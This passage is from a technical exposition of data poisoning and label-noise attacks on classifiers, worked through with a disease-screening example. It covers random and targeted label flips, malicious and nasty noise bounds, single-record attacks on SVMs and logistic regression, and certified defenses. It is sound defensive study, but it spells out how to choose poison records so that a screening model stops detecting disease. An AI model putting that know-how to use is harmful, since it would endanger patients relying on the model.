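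van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, changed the loss instead. Their "unhinged" loss, φ(z) = 1 − z, is convex, and φ(z) + φ(−z) always equals 2, so random flips leave its minimiser unchanged as long as there is a cap on the size of the weights. It classifies all four examples above correctly. They also showed that a strong penalty on large weights makes most standard methods behave in the same way. Such a penalty keeps f close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line.

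But robustness to noise only means doing no worse than on clean data. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed another data set that a line can separate perfectly, but on which minimising the unhinged loss gives a classifier that gets half the examples wrong, with or without flipped labels. The unhinged loss rewards extra confidence on an example that is already right as much as progress on one that is wrong. They acknowledged that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. Another option is to use a non-convex loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* reports experiments from 2014 in which a boosting algorithm with such a loss withstood random flips.

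### Relabelling one class

An attacker who wants the programme to miss cases has no reason to flip labels evenly. Suppose a fraction α of the positive labels become negative and a fraction β of the negative labels become positive, at random within each class. A person with score x then has a positive label either because the person is sick and the label survived, or because the person is healthy and the label flipped. As *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives,

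η̃(x) = (1 − α)η(x) + β(1 − η(x)) = (1 − α − β)η(x) + β.

If only positive labels change, β is zero and the poisoned posterior is η̃(x) = (1 − α)η(x). The learner predicts disease when η̃(x) exceeds 1/2, so the true posterior η(x) has to exceed 1/[2(1 − α)]. For α = 30%, η̃(x) is 0.7η(x) and the cut-off on the true posterior rises from 0.5 to 0.714.

In the screening programme, relabelling 30% of the sick as healthy changes 3% of all labels and raises the score cut-off from 2.10 to 2.56. Out of 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, the classifier finds 29 of the sick instead of 46. It also wrongly flags about 5 healthy people instead of 16. The drop in false alarms offsets most of the extra missed cases, so accuracy falls only from 93.0% to 92.4%. The table gives the results of relabelling other fractions, for a learner that reaches the Bayes rule of the poisoned data.

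| Positives relabelled | Share of all labels | Score cut-off | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.10 | 46% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.21 | 42% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 2% | 2.35 | 36% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 3% | 2.56 | 29% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 4% | 2.90 | 18% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 5% | none | 0% | 90.0% |

At 50%, no posterior is high enough for a positive prediction, so the classifier answers "no disease" to everybody.

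Flips in the other direction move the cut-off much less. Changing 3% of all labels from "no disease" to "disease" mislabels only one healthy person in 30 and moves the cut-off from 2.10 to about 2.06. Near the cut-off there are about as many sick people as healthy ones, so relabelling 30% of the sick has a far larger effect there than relabelling 3.3% of the healthy. An attacker can therefore make a classifier miss a rare disease by changing fewer labels than a common one would require.

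AUROC stays at 0.92 in every row of the table if it is computed from the poisoned posterior. As long as α + β is below 1, η̃(x) rises whenever η(x) does, so the ranking of patients does not change. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that a learner can optimise AUROC or balanced error (the average of the error rates in the two classes) without knowing the flip rates. This kind of poisoning therefore damages the cut-off much more than the information in the scores, and someone with a trusted set of labels could reset the cut-off.

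### Flips chosen by input

So far the flips have been random within each class. If the flip rate ρ(x) varies with the input but is the same for both labels at that input, then

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − 1/2),

and the Bayes prediction survives wherever ρ(x) is below 1/2. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that any algorithm that approaches the best possible risk on data with this kind of noise also does so on the clean distribution.

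Such an algorithm needs a family of rules that contains the Bayes rule or comes arbitrarily close to it. In a more limited family, uneven flips can change the ranking of classifiers, because an error at x counts with weight 1 − 2ρ(x). A classifier that makes its errors where the labels are noisiest therefore looks better than it is. The weights don't matter if some classifier makes no errors, which is consistent with *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), whose guarantees for uneven noise require the lowest possible clean risk to be zero. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) also finds that the posterior a learner estimates depends on where the flips fall as well as how many there are.

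An attacker can concentrate flips at the scores where the fewest are needed to change the majority label. To change it from "disease" to "no disease" at a score x, the attacker has to relabel slightly more than a fraction η(x) − 1/2 of the people with that score, which is close to zero just above the cut-off.

In a set of 10,000 screening records, about 172 sick people and 114 healthy ones have scores between 2.10 and 2.56. Relabelling about 30 of the sick people as healthy raises the cut-off to 2.56, if the changes are spread so that "no disease" labels slightly outnumber "disease" labels at every score in that interval. Random relabelling took 300 flips to have the same effect. About 150 well-chosen flips, or 1.5% of all labels, stop the classifier from ever predicting disease, compared with 500 random ones.

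These numbers hold for a learner that minimises errors and a sample that closely matches the distribution, so a real attacker would need a margin for chance differences between the two. The 30 flips cause an excess risk of 0.6 percentage points. This is twice the share of labels changed, which is the most that flipping that share can cause for such a learner.

### Linear models and random forests

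In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured how random label flips affect three standard methods, including a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, each with ten classes. They trained on 8,000 images after replacing the labels of a random 5%, 10% or 20% with random wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

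| Data and method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

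In theory, none of these flips should change the Bayes prediction. With ten classes and random wrong labels, the most likely class stays the most likely until 90% of labels are wrong. The forests come close to this, losing at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance in a test of 2,000 images. Logistic regression loses 7 points on MNIST, and the linear SVM loses up to 6.6 on Fashion-MNIST.

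Mansour and colleagues' argument would predict this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for the argument. A linear classifier for ten classes of 784-pixel images has 7,850 parameters, almost as many as there were training images. The linear models may therefore have lost accuracy mainly by fitting individual wrong labels. More data would reduce that problem, whereas the failures of convex losses described above persist even with unlimited data. A test with many more images could separate the two explanations. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed and chose the flipped images at random, so we can't infer from the forests' good results how they would perform against an attacker who picks which labels to change.

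## The most error a share of poison can cause when the loss is bounded

The 30 well-chosen flips did as much damage as 300 random ones. But if the learner minimises a loss that always lies between 0 and some number B, the harm to performance on clean data has an upper limit, however carefully the attacker chooses the examples. That limit depends only on B and the poison share.

### The comparison bound

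Let f_P be the classifier with the lowest average loss on the clean distribution, and f_Q the one with the lowest average loss on the mixture. Then f_Q does at least as well as f_P on the mixture:

(1 − ε)L_P(f_Q) + εL_Q(f_Q) ≤ (1 − ε)L_P(f_P) + εL_Q(f_P).

Collecting the clean terms on the left and dividing by 1 − ε gives

L_P(f_Q) − L_P(f_P) ≤ r·[L_Q(f_P) − L_Q(f_Q)] ≤ rB,

where r = ε/(1 − ε) is the relative budget. The last step holds because two losses between 0 and B differ by at most B.

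For the 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the left side is the excess risk. A 3% poison share can therefore add at most 3.1 percentage points to the clean risk, and a 10% share at most 11.1. If training stops at an average loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount a, the bound grows by a/(1 − ε). The bound holds for any P and any family of classifiers, but only if B is finite. The logistic and hinge losses have no maximum, so the bound does not apply to most classifiers in practical use.

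The expression in square brackets is largest when f_P gets every poison example wrong and f_Q gets every one right. An attacker can easily arrange this in the screening programme if training picks the cut-off with the fewest errors. With 9,700 clean records and 300 poison records, a share of 3%, the original cut-off of 2.1 misclassifies about 680 of the clean records.

Suppose all 300 poison records have a score of 6 and the label "no disease". The original cut-off now makes 980 errors. A cut-off just above 6 gets all the poison right but misses practically all the sick people in the clean data, for a total of 970 errors. Training picks this cut-off because it makes fewer errors, so the programme stops detecting the disease and the clean risk rises from 7.0% to 10.0%.

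Suppose instead that the 300 records have a score of 1.4 and the label "disease". The cut-off drops to 1.4, where the classifier makes about 971 errors. The clean risk is again 10.0%, but sensitivity rises from 46% to 73%, and the number of healthy people wrongly flagged rises from 16 to 73 in every 1,000 people screened. This attack harms different patients from the first, although both bring the risk within about 0.1 percentage points of the ceiling.

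### Two truths that produce the same data

Could a cleverer learner beat the bound? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can promise to, using what they call the method of induced distributions. The idea is to find two possible truths, and an attack for each, such that the learner sees the same distribution either way. Their proof used separate supplies of positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a simpler one with a single supply, which works as follows with a tolerated error of 10%:

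1. Out of every 1,000 clean records, 900 come from patients with a pattern of findings u and 100 from patients with a pattern v. Everybody with u is healthy.
2. Under the first truth, everybody with v is sick. Under the second, everybody with v is healthy. A classifier that is wrong about v has a clean risk of 10%.
3. For every 1,000 clean records, the attacker adds 100 with pattern v and the false label.
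4. Under either truth, the pool now contains 900 healthy patients with u, 100 sick patients with v and 100 healthy patients with v.

A learner that answers correctly under one truth must answer wrongly under the other, and adding more records in the same proportions would not change this. The relative budget and the error it forces are both 10%, so the comparison bound is tight.

The poison share is 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%. In general, a learner can guarantee an error below τ only if the poison share is below τ/(1 + τ). This threshold is the formula ε = r/(1 + r) with τ in place of r. An attacker who controls a larger share can submit honest records with the surplus.

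Kearns and Li's own version requires the error to stay below τ among the positives and among the negatives separately, which is closer to what a clinic wants, and gives the same threshold. They also found that learners trained only on positive examples tolerate much less poison. For rules of the form "positive if all of these findings are present", with n possible findings, the threshold is below τ/(n − 1). With 21 findings and a tolerated error of 10%, that bound is 0.5%. The attacker can now exploit 21 possible true rules, each of which excludes a different pattern of findings. If the attacker adds the excluded pattern as often as each of the others occurs, the training data look the same whichever rule is true.

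Just below the threshold, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can take at least about dτ/Δ² examples, where Δ is the gap between the threshold and the actual noise rate, and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed.

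### Replaced records and flipped labels

An attacker who alters clean records can do up to twice as much damage as the share altered. With the replacement model P − εA + εQ, the same comparison gives

L_P(f_Q) − L_P(f_P) ≤ ε[L_A(f_Q) − L_A(f_P)] + ε[L_Q(f_P) − L_Q(f_Q)] ≤ 2εB.

The first bracket comes from the records the attacker removed, which may all have favoured f_P, and the second from their substitutes, which may all favour f_Q. Flipping the label of a patient on whom the two classifiers disagree replaces a record that favours f_P with one that favours f_Q. Altering 3% of records can therefore raise the clean risk by up to 6 percentage points, whereas adding the same share of poісoned records can raise it by at most 3.1. The 150 flips that stopped the screening classifier from ever predicting disease reached the limit of twice the altered share, since they changed 1.5% of the labels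 and raised the clean risk by 3.0 points.

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced the nasty adversary and proved that no learner can guarantee an error below 2ε against it. They also proved that, with enough data, a learner can reach any error above 2ε if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. The two-truths argument needs only a small change. If 60 patients in every 1,000 have pattern v, the attacker relabels 30 of them, or 3% of all records. Under either truth, the learner then sees 30 patients with v labelled sick and 30 labelled healthy, and a wrong guess misclassifies all 60, or 6% of patients.

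In that example, a single input accounts for all the damage. Diochnos's attack on diagnoses that depend only on the number of findings achieves nearly the same factor without such an input, since all combinations of findings are equally likely and each is extremely rare. For flips of 6% of the labels to push error past a tolerated 10%, his proof requires each number of findings to cover less than 2% of patients, which takes about 1,600 possible findings. An attacker could succeed with fewer possible findings by targeting numbers of findings whose shares of patients add up to just over 10%.

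### Tossing a coin, and what this means for ordinary data

In the example with 100 added records, a classifier that tosses a coin for every patient with v misclassifies half of them on average under either truth, so its clean risk is 5% rather than 10%. Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for randomised classifiers, but that seems to be wrong for this theorem, because the coin-tossing classifier meets the 10% target under both truths.

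In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) worked out how much a learner can lower its error by using randomness when some rule in the family is always correct. The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data, and its value for ε = 3%.

| Attack | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε), or 3.1% | half of ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5% |
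| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2ε, or 6% | 3ε/2, or 4.5% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2ε, or 6% | ε, or 3% |
| Label flips chosen by the attacker | 2ε, or 6% | ε, or 3% |

The figure of 3ε/2 follows from a conversion by Blanc and colleagues. If a learner has error τ under malicious noise and works for any input distribution, there is a learner with error of about τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. This second learner is accurate on the patients who remain but may be wrong about everybody the attacker removed, which adds ε. Setting τ to half of ε/(1 − ε) gives 3ε/2. Blanc and colleagues also proved that no learner can avoid this extra error.

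A learner that knows the true distribution of inputs can do better because it can detect that some kinds of patient are missing or over-represented. A large enough set of trustworthy records without diagnoses would suffice. Blanc leaves open whether a fast algorithm can reach that error.

Blanc also points out that the limits for deterministic classifiers depend on a "heavy" input, one that recurs often in the data. Without heavy inputs, a learner can toss the coin once for each possible input and fix the answers, which gives a deterministic classifier with about the same error as the randomised one. Symptom checklists do repeat, but X-rays and scores measured to several decimal places hardly ever repeat exactly. For data like these, the two-truths argument overstates the error that even the best learner must make by up to a factor of two.

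This offers little reassurance about a learner that simply minimises errors. Diochnos's example and the screening attacks both came close to the full bound without needing any clean input to be heavy. The screening data are also ordinary, consisting of two overlapping normal distributions.

The screening attacks are much easier to detect than the attack using patterns u and v. A set of 9,700 clean records should contain nobody with a score of 6, so 300 such people, all supposedly healthy, would be suspicious. With u and v, inspecting the data cannot reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned data are exactly what the other truth would have produced. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to a learner with no outside information about v. Thirty records with trusted diagnoses would have a 96% chance of including at least one patient with v, and one such patient is enough to show which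 truth holds.

### Attackers who see the data first

In the example with added records, the attacker always submits v with the false label. This is a fixed distribution Q, so the attacker doesn't need to see any data. Even the weakest kind of attacker can therefore reach the comparison bound.

Even the strongest attacker, who sees the clean records before choosing the poison, can hardly exceed this bound. The same derivation works for an actual set of records, with averages over the clean and poison records in place of L_P and L_Q, however the attacker chose the poison. On the clean records, f_Q's average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most rB. Uniform convergence extends this bound to the clean distribution with a small allowance for chance, so seeing the sample gains an indiscriminate attacker at most that allowance against a learner that minimises errors.

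Blanc and Valiant (2024) show in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that, for statistical tasks in general, a learner can neutralise the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the data. The learner collects a much larger data set than it needs and trains on a random subsample, so an attacker who has coordinated changes across the whole set can't know which records will end up together. However, their bound on the size of the full set grows as the fourth power of the subsample size, so a subsample of 1,000 would call for about 10¹² records, before other factors.

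Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. One of the paper's examples is estimating how many distinct values a source produces when all are equally likely. If there are up to m possible values, about √m draws are enough against an attacker who deletes records according to a fixed plan, because the learner can estimate the number of values from how often they repeat. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the learner then needs close to m draws.

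### Attacks on one chosen patient

Seeing the whole data set is far more useful to an attacker who cares about a single test case. The √m attacks of Mahloujifar and colleagues rely on this. Let δ be the probability that training on m clean records gives a wrong answer for a particular patient. Take the distance between two training sets to be the number of records in which they differ. A standard concentration inequality implies that the probability of drawing a training set more than b replacements away from all the harmful ones is at most

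e^(−b²/m)/δ.

Setting this equal to γ and solving for b gives a budget of √(m·ln(1/(δγ))), which lets the attacker succeed with probability at least 1 − γ. The attacker can raise the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 99% by replacing about 300 records in 10,000, or about 3,000 in a million. The starting chance has little effect on the budget. If it were one in a million, about 430 replacements in 10,000 would be enough.

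Replacing 300 records in 10,000 can add at most 6 percentage points to the clean risk of an error-minimising classifier, allowing for sampling error. An attack on a single patient can still succeed within this limit, because one patient makes up almost none of P and the attacker may need a different set of substitutes for each target. Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this kind of targeted attack with earlier attacks, in which the attacker had to decide about each record before seeing the next, and which increased the error only in proportion to the share of records altered.

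Subsampling would weaken the attack. If 3,000 records in a million are poison, a random subsample of 300 contains about one of them on average. But the learner would have to discard 99.97% of its data.

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found the lowest error a learner can guarantee when an attacker knows the test case and corrupts a share ε of the training set to make the learner misclassify it. If some rule in the family is always correct, the error is on the order of dε, a result they credit to Hanneke and colleagues (2022). If no rule is perfect, the excess error is about √(dε), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and one record in 1,000 corrupted, those expressions come to 1% and 10%, so targeted poisoning is much more damaging when the diagnosis is already uncertain. Only randomised learners can achieve the second rate, because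 an attacker can push a deterministic learner's error close to 100% with little poison. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can see the learner's random choices.

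## Why the losses used in practice can do worse, and which datasets resist

For a learner that minimises errors, a relative budget of 3% can add at most 3 percentage points to the clean risk. With the hinge or logistic loss, each poison example can do as much damage as the clean classifier's loss on the worst example the attacker may insert, and that loss grows with the example's distance from the boundary.

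### One record against fifty

Suppose a training set contains 50 sick patients, who all score +1, and 50 healthy ones, who all score −1. The line f(x) = x classifies everybody correctly with a hinge loss of zero. An attacker adds one record with a very high score M and the label "no disease".

On that record, f(x) = x has a hinge loss of 1 + M. The constant f(x) = −1, which classifies everyone as healthy, has a loss of 2 on each of the 50 sick patients and zero on everyone else, including the added record, for a total of 100. Once M exceeds 99, the constant has a lower total loss than f(x) = x, and no other line does better. The SVM therefore classifies all 50 sick patients as healthy because of one added record, and the clean risk rises from 0% to 50% with a relative budget of 1%. A learner that minimised the number of errors would keep a cut-off between −1 and 1 and misclassify only the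 added record.

The logistic loss behaves in much the same way. Once M exceeds 101, the fitted line slopes downwards and misses all 50 sick patients.

With the logistic loss, the pull of an example on the slope w equals its score multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability can't exceed 1, but the score can be arbitrarily large. In the original screening programme, adding ten records with a score of 100 and the label "no disease" to 10,000 clean ones moves the cut-off from 2.1 to about 4.0. Sensitivity drops from 46% to about 2%, and the clean risk rises from 7.0% to 9.8%. This rise is 28 times the largest that the same ten records could cause for an error-minimising learner. A single record with a score of 1,000 would have roughly the same effect as the ten.

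Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that anyone who trains naively on such data is "doomed to failure". But a score of 100 is easy to reject, so the damage depends heavily on which examples are admissible.

### Flipping the labels of distant points

An attacker who can only change labels is limited to real patients' scores. Convex losses still give this attacker an advantage, because the patients farthest from the boundary have the most influence.

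*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) studies linear rules without an intercept on normally distributed inputs, where one rule is always correct until the attacker flips some labels. It constructs a single pattern of flips, all among points beyond a certain distance from the origin, that tilts the rule found by minimising any convex, non-decreasing loss. The size of the tilt depends on the far points' share of the total distance from the origin, summed over all points, rather than on their number. In two dimensions, the farthest 1% of normally distributed points account for about 2.7% of that total.

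Let t be the error of the best rule on the flipped data, which is at most the share of labels flipped. The learned rule's error is at least a constant times t·√log(1/t), so the ratio of its error to t grows without limit as t shrinks, though very slowly. The ratio grows faster when extreme inputs are more common. A smoothed version of the 0-1 loss, which is bounded but not convex, keeps the error within a constant factor of t.

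The constants in the lower bound are far too small to predict the effect of, say, a 1% flip rate. Flipped labels can also do much less harm on ordinary data than in the theorem. In Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment, logistic regression's accuracy fell by less than the share of labels flipped, but the flips were random and the pixel values had a fixed range.

### The exact worst case for two normal classes

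Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on a hinge-loss learner in one simple case. The two classes are equally common, and their scores follow normal distributions with means γ₁ < γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The attacker may add any score between −u and u with either label. The learner may choose any intercept b, but its slope has to be +1 or −1. (The theorem also requires the midpoint between the two means to lie at least 1 inside the admissible range.)

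The attacker's best poison then consists of at most two kinds of record: those with the lowest admissible score and the label "disease", and those with the highest admissible score and the label "no disease". Under the hinge loss, each poison record pulls the intercept up by one unit, pulls it down by one unit, or has no effect. The attacker can move every record to one of the two extremes without changing the total pull, and this never reduces the loss on the poison records for a correctly oriented line.

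There are two possible outcomes. Write D = γ₂ − γ₁ for the distance between the class means, and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without poison, the clean risk is Φ(−D/2σ). If the attack only shifts the boundary, the risk becomes

½·Φ((2s − D)/2σ) + ½·Φ((−2s − D)/2σ),

where s is the largest distance that the budget can move the cut-off from the midpoint. If the attack reverses the classifier, so that it calls high scores healthy and low scores sick, the risk becomes

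Φ(D/2σ).

Reversal is possible when the attacker can make the training loss of the best upward-sloping line at least as large as that of the best downward-sloping line. The downward-sloping line fits both kinds of poison record with zero loss, so all of its loss comes from the clean data, which it fits poorly.

Suppose half the patients in the screening data are sick, and we subtract 1 from every score so that healthy patients average −1 and sick patients average +1. The clean risk is 15.9%. With a relative budget of 3%, the attacker can shift the cut-off by only 0.075, which adds 0.07 percentage points to the risk.

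To reverse the classifier, the attacker splits the poison equally between the two extremes. The correct line then has a loss of 0.40 on the clean data plus 0.03·(1 + u) from the poison, while the reversed line has a total loss of 2.01. The totals are equal at u ≈ 53. The classifier misclassifies 84% of patients if the laboratory accepts scores that extreme, but the same amount of poison has almost no effect if the laboratory accepts only scores between −50 and 50.

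An ordinary SVM can choose any slope, which helps the attacker. With the same two poison points, it reverses as soon as r·u exceeds 1, at a u of about 33. Suya and colleagues left the exact theory to future work, but they simulated this case with poison at one extreme only. The test error rose gradually with u once u was large enough. Extreme records make the learner shrink the slope, so the values of f for clean patients cluster near zero, and a small change in the intercept moves the cut-off a long way. The ten records with a score of 100 also did this, reducing the slope from 2 to about 0.6.

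For the fixed slope, simulations with 10,000 training points agreed with the theorem. The error after poisoning fell steadily as D/σ rose, and the best existing attacks did about as much damage as the optimal one.

### A bound for any linear classifier

Real classifiers use many features, and nobody has an exact solution for them. But a linear classifier reduces each input x to one number, w·x, before adding the intercept, so Suya and colleagues measured the data along that one direction. They used the weights of the classifier trained on clean data and defined three quantities:

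- The separation is the distance between the average values of w·x in the two classes.
- The spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes. It is the square root of the average of the two class variances, weighted by how common each class is.
- The projected width, W, is the largest value of w·x that an admissible input can have minus the smallest.

For the hinge loss, and leaving aside the penalty on large weights, their bound is

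R(f_Q) ≤ L_P(f_P) + r·(1 + W).

The proof has four steps:

1. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every wrong answer, so R(f_Q) ≤ L_P(f_Q).
2. The loss is never negative, so adding r·L_Q(f_Q) to the right side keeps the inequality true.
3. Training minimises that sum, so replacing f_Q by f_P in it cannot make it smaller.
4. If the clean boundary passes through the admissible set, f_P is at most W in absolute value on any admissible input. Its hinge loss there is therefore at most 1 + W.

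The same argument works for other convex losses that depend only on y·f(x), with 1 + W replaced by the loss at y·f(x) = −W. The logistic loss must first be rescaled, because the first step requires a loss of at least 1 at the boundary and the logistic loss there is about 0.7.

The first term of the bound is the clean classifier's loss, which is small when the classes are far apart and tightly grouped. The second term is the budget multiplied by the greatest loss a single poison example can cause. A dataset with a small total must be robust, but a large total does not show that it is vulnerable. For example, for the balanced screening data with admissible scores between −10 and 10, the width is 20 and the bound is 103%, which is uninformative because the risk can never exceed 100%. The exact theorem limits the risk in that case to about 15.9%.

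### Seven benchmarks at a 3% budget

Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on undefended linear SVMs, at a relative budget of 3%. The tasks were three pairs of MNIST digits, the Adult census records, the Dogfish photographs (dogs against fish) and Enron emails (spam against legitimate mail). They also made a "Filtered Enron" by removing the 3% of emails closest to the boundary learned from clean data. The table gives the rise in error under the most damaging attack. Rescaling the weights changes separation, spread and width by the same factor, so the last two columns give their ratios.

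| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Rise, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

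The SVM's error rose about as much as an error-minimising learner's could on the first three datasets, and more than ten times as much on the two Enron sets. Logistic regression's error similarly rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points on the first three and by about 33 points on Enron.

Both ratios, class separation to spread and class separation to width, are high for the datasets where the attack did little damage and very low for those where it did a lot. Neither ratio alone is enough to explain the damage. Dogfish has a higher ratio of separation to spread than the digits 4 and 9, yet the attack on Dogfish did more damage, which fits its lower ratio of separation to width.

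The ratios for Enron are probably low because the data is text. Steinhardt and colleagues saw a similar weakness in IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 89,527 distinct words as features. Most of these words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so they don't move the two classes farther apart, but they give an attacker many more ways to build an extreme example.

### What the error before poisoning reveals

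A classifier that makes few errors can still be easy to poison, as Filtered Enron shows. Removing the borderline emails cut the initial error from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attack then added 33.1 points, slightly more than before. The borderline emails were not the main reason the dataset was vulnerable, because the attacker could still insert extreme examples and the bulk of the two classes still lay close together relative to the width.

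On Adult, by contrast, the SVM gets more than a fifth of the clean records wrong, but the best attack adds only 3.2 percentage points to its error. A hospital therefore can't tell from its classifier's accuracy on clean test data whether it would resist poisoning.

Adult also provides the weakest evidence for the ratios. The table's ratios use only the test records that the clean classifier got right. For Adult, this discards the fifth of the records that lie on the wrong side of the boundary, which automatically pushes the class averages apart and reduces the spread. Over all test records, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's 1.15. Suya and colleagues defend leaving out the misclassified records by arguing that only correctly classified records can become new errors, and they report that the ratios over all records track the final error instead.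 The argument is sensible, but they had only one dataset with a high initial error to check it on.

The 7.9-point rise in error on Dogfish comes from pooling the test images with the clean training images. After poisoning, the error was 31.8% on the test images and 6.5% on the clean training images. The attackers could see the test images, and with only 1,800 training images their poison fitted those test images closely. On test images alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

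### Correlation and cause

Suya and colleagues say that their benchmark results show correlation, not causality. The benchmark has only seven datasets from four sources, and emails differ from handwritten digits in many other ways.

Two further experiments on MNIST 1–7 come closer to showing a cause. In the first, the researchers let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to a maximum c, instead of the valid range of 0 to 1. The clean data and the clean classifier stayed the same, so only the width changed.

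| Largest pixel value allowed | Separation / width | Rise in error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

A larger admissible set can never weaken the best attack, since the attacker can ignore the extra options. In the experiment, a tenfold range gave only about six times the damage, which I expect few people would have guessed.

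The second experiment replaced digits far from the boundary with copies of digits close to it. The ratio of separation to spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The ratio of separation to width also fell by about half, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two ratios.

For neural networks, the researchers computed the ratios on the features in the last layer. The ratios correctly ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 by vulnerability when both networks were small and similar. With a much deeper network, CIFAR-10 had better ratios than MNIST, but the attack did more damage to it (13.7 points, against 9.6 for MNIST). The ratios are therefore a reasonable way to compare datasets under one kind of learner, but it is doubtful that they can be used to compare learners.

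### Upper limits from min-max bounds

A small rise in error might only mean that nobody has found the right attack. On Enron, several attacks did less damage when their budget grew, which an optimal attack never does under the conditions of the padding theorem. To show that a dataset is robust, we need a limit on the damage that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

Steinhardt and colleagues had already found a way to compute one, and their method inspired the general bound above. The third step of that proof compares the poisoned classifier with the clean one, but any other linear classifier f would do. The best choice gives

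minimum over f of [L_clean(f) + r × (largest loss of f on any admissible example)],

where L_clean is the average loss on the clean training set. For a convex loss, the whole expression is convex in f, so an algorithm can minimise it efficiently as long as it can find the worst admissible example for a given f. Their algorithm alternates between the two tasks. It finds the example with the highest loss under the current classifier, adjusts the classifier to reduce the combined loss, and repeats.

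The sequence of worst examples is also a candidate attack. The combined training loss it causes is a lower limit on the worst case. For a fixed admissible set, the upper and lower limits converge as the number of poison examples grows.

The limit applies to the loss on the clean and poison examples together. To extend it to new cases, we must assume that the classifier does about as well on them as on the clean training data. If the victim removes outliers first, we must also assume that this discards little useful clean data.

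Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to SVMs protected by an idealised filter, which removes examples too far from the true centre of their class. Even at a relative budget of 30%, the bound on the error was 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack they tried produced an error above 4%. On IMDB, a budget of 3% was enough to raise the error by 11 points, from 12% to 23%. A later attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, which Suya and colleagues cite, raised it by 19 points, so the first attack was well short of the worst case.

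The true centres are unknown in practice. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, an attack with a 30% budget shifted the estimates and raised the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%.

The limits are much looser without a filter. At a 3% budget, Suya and colleagues computed an upper limit of 20.1% for the error on MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached 3.6%, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where it reached 8.7%. They suspect the highest achievable error is closer to what the attacks reached, because the hinge loss can be far above the error rate. They may well be right, but the calculation does not rule out an attack on MNIST 1–7 that causes several times more error than any known one.

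### Attempts at exact answers

Part of the gap comes from including the poison's own loss in the bound. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, removed this part of the gap by maximising the loss on the clean data alone. Their attacker adds a fixed number of records with labels chosen in advance and picks the features of those records, each between 0 and 1. The victim fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

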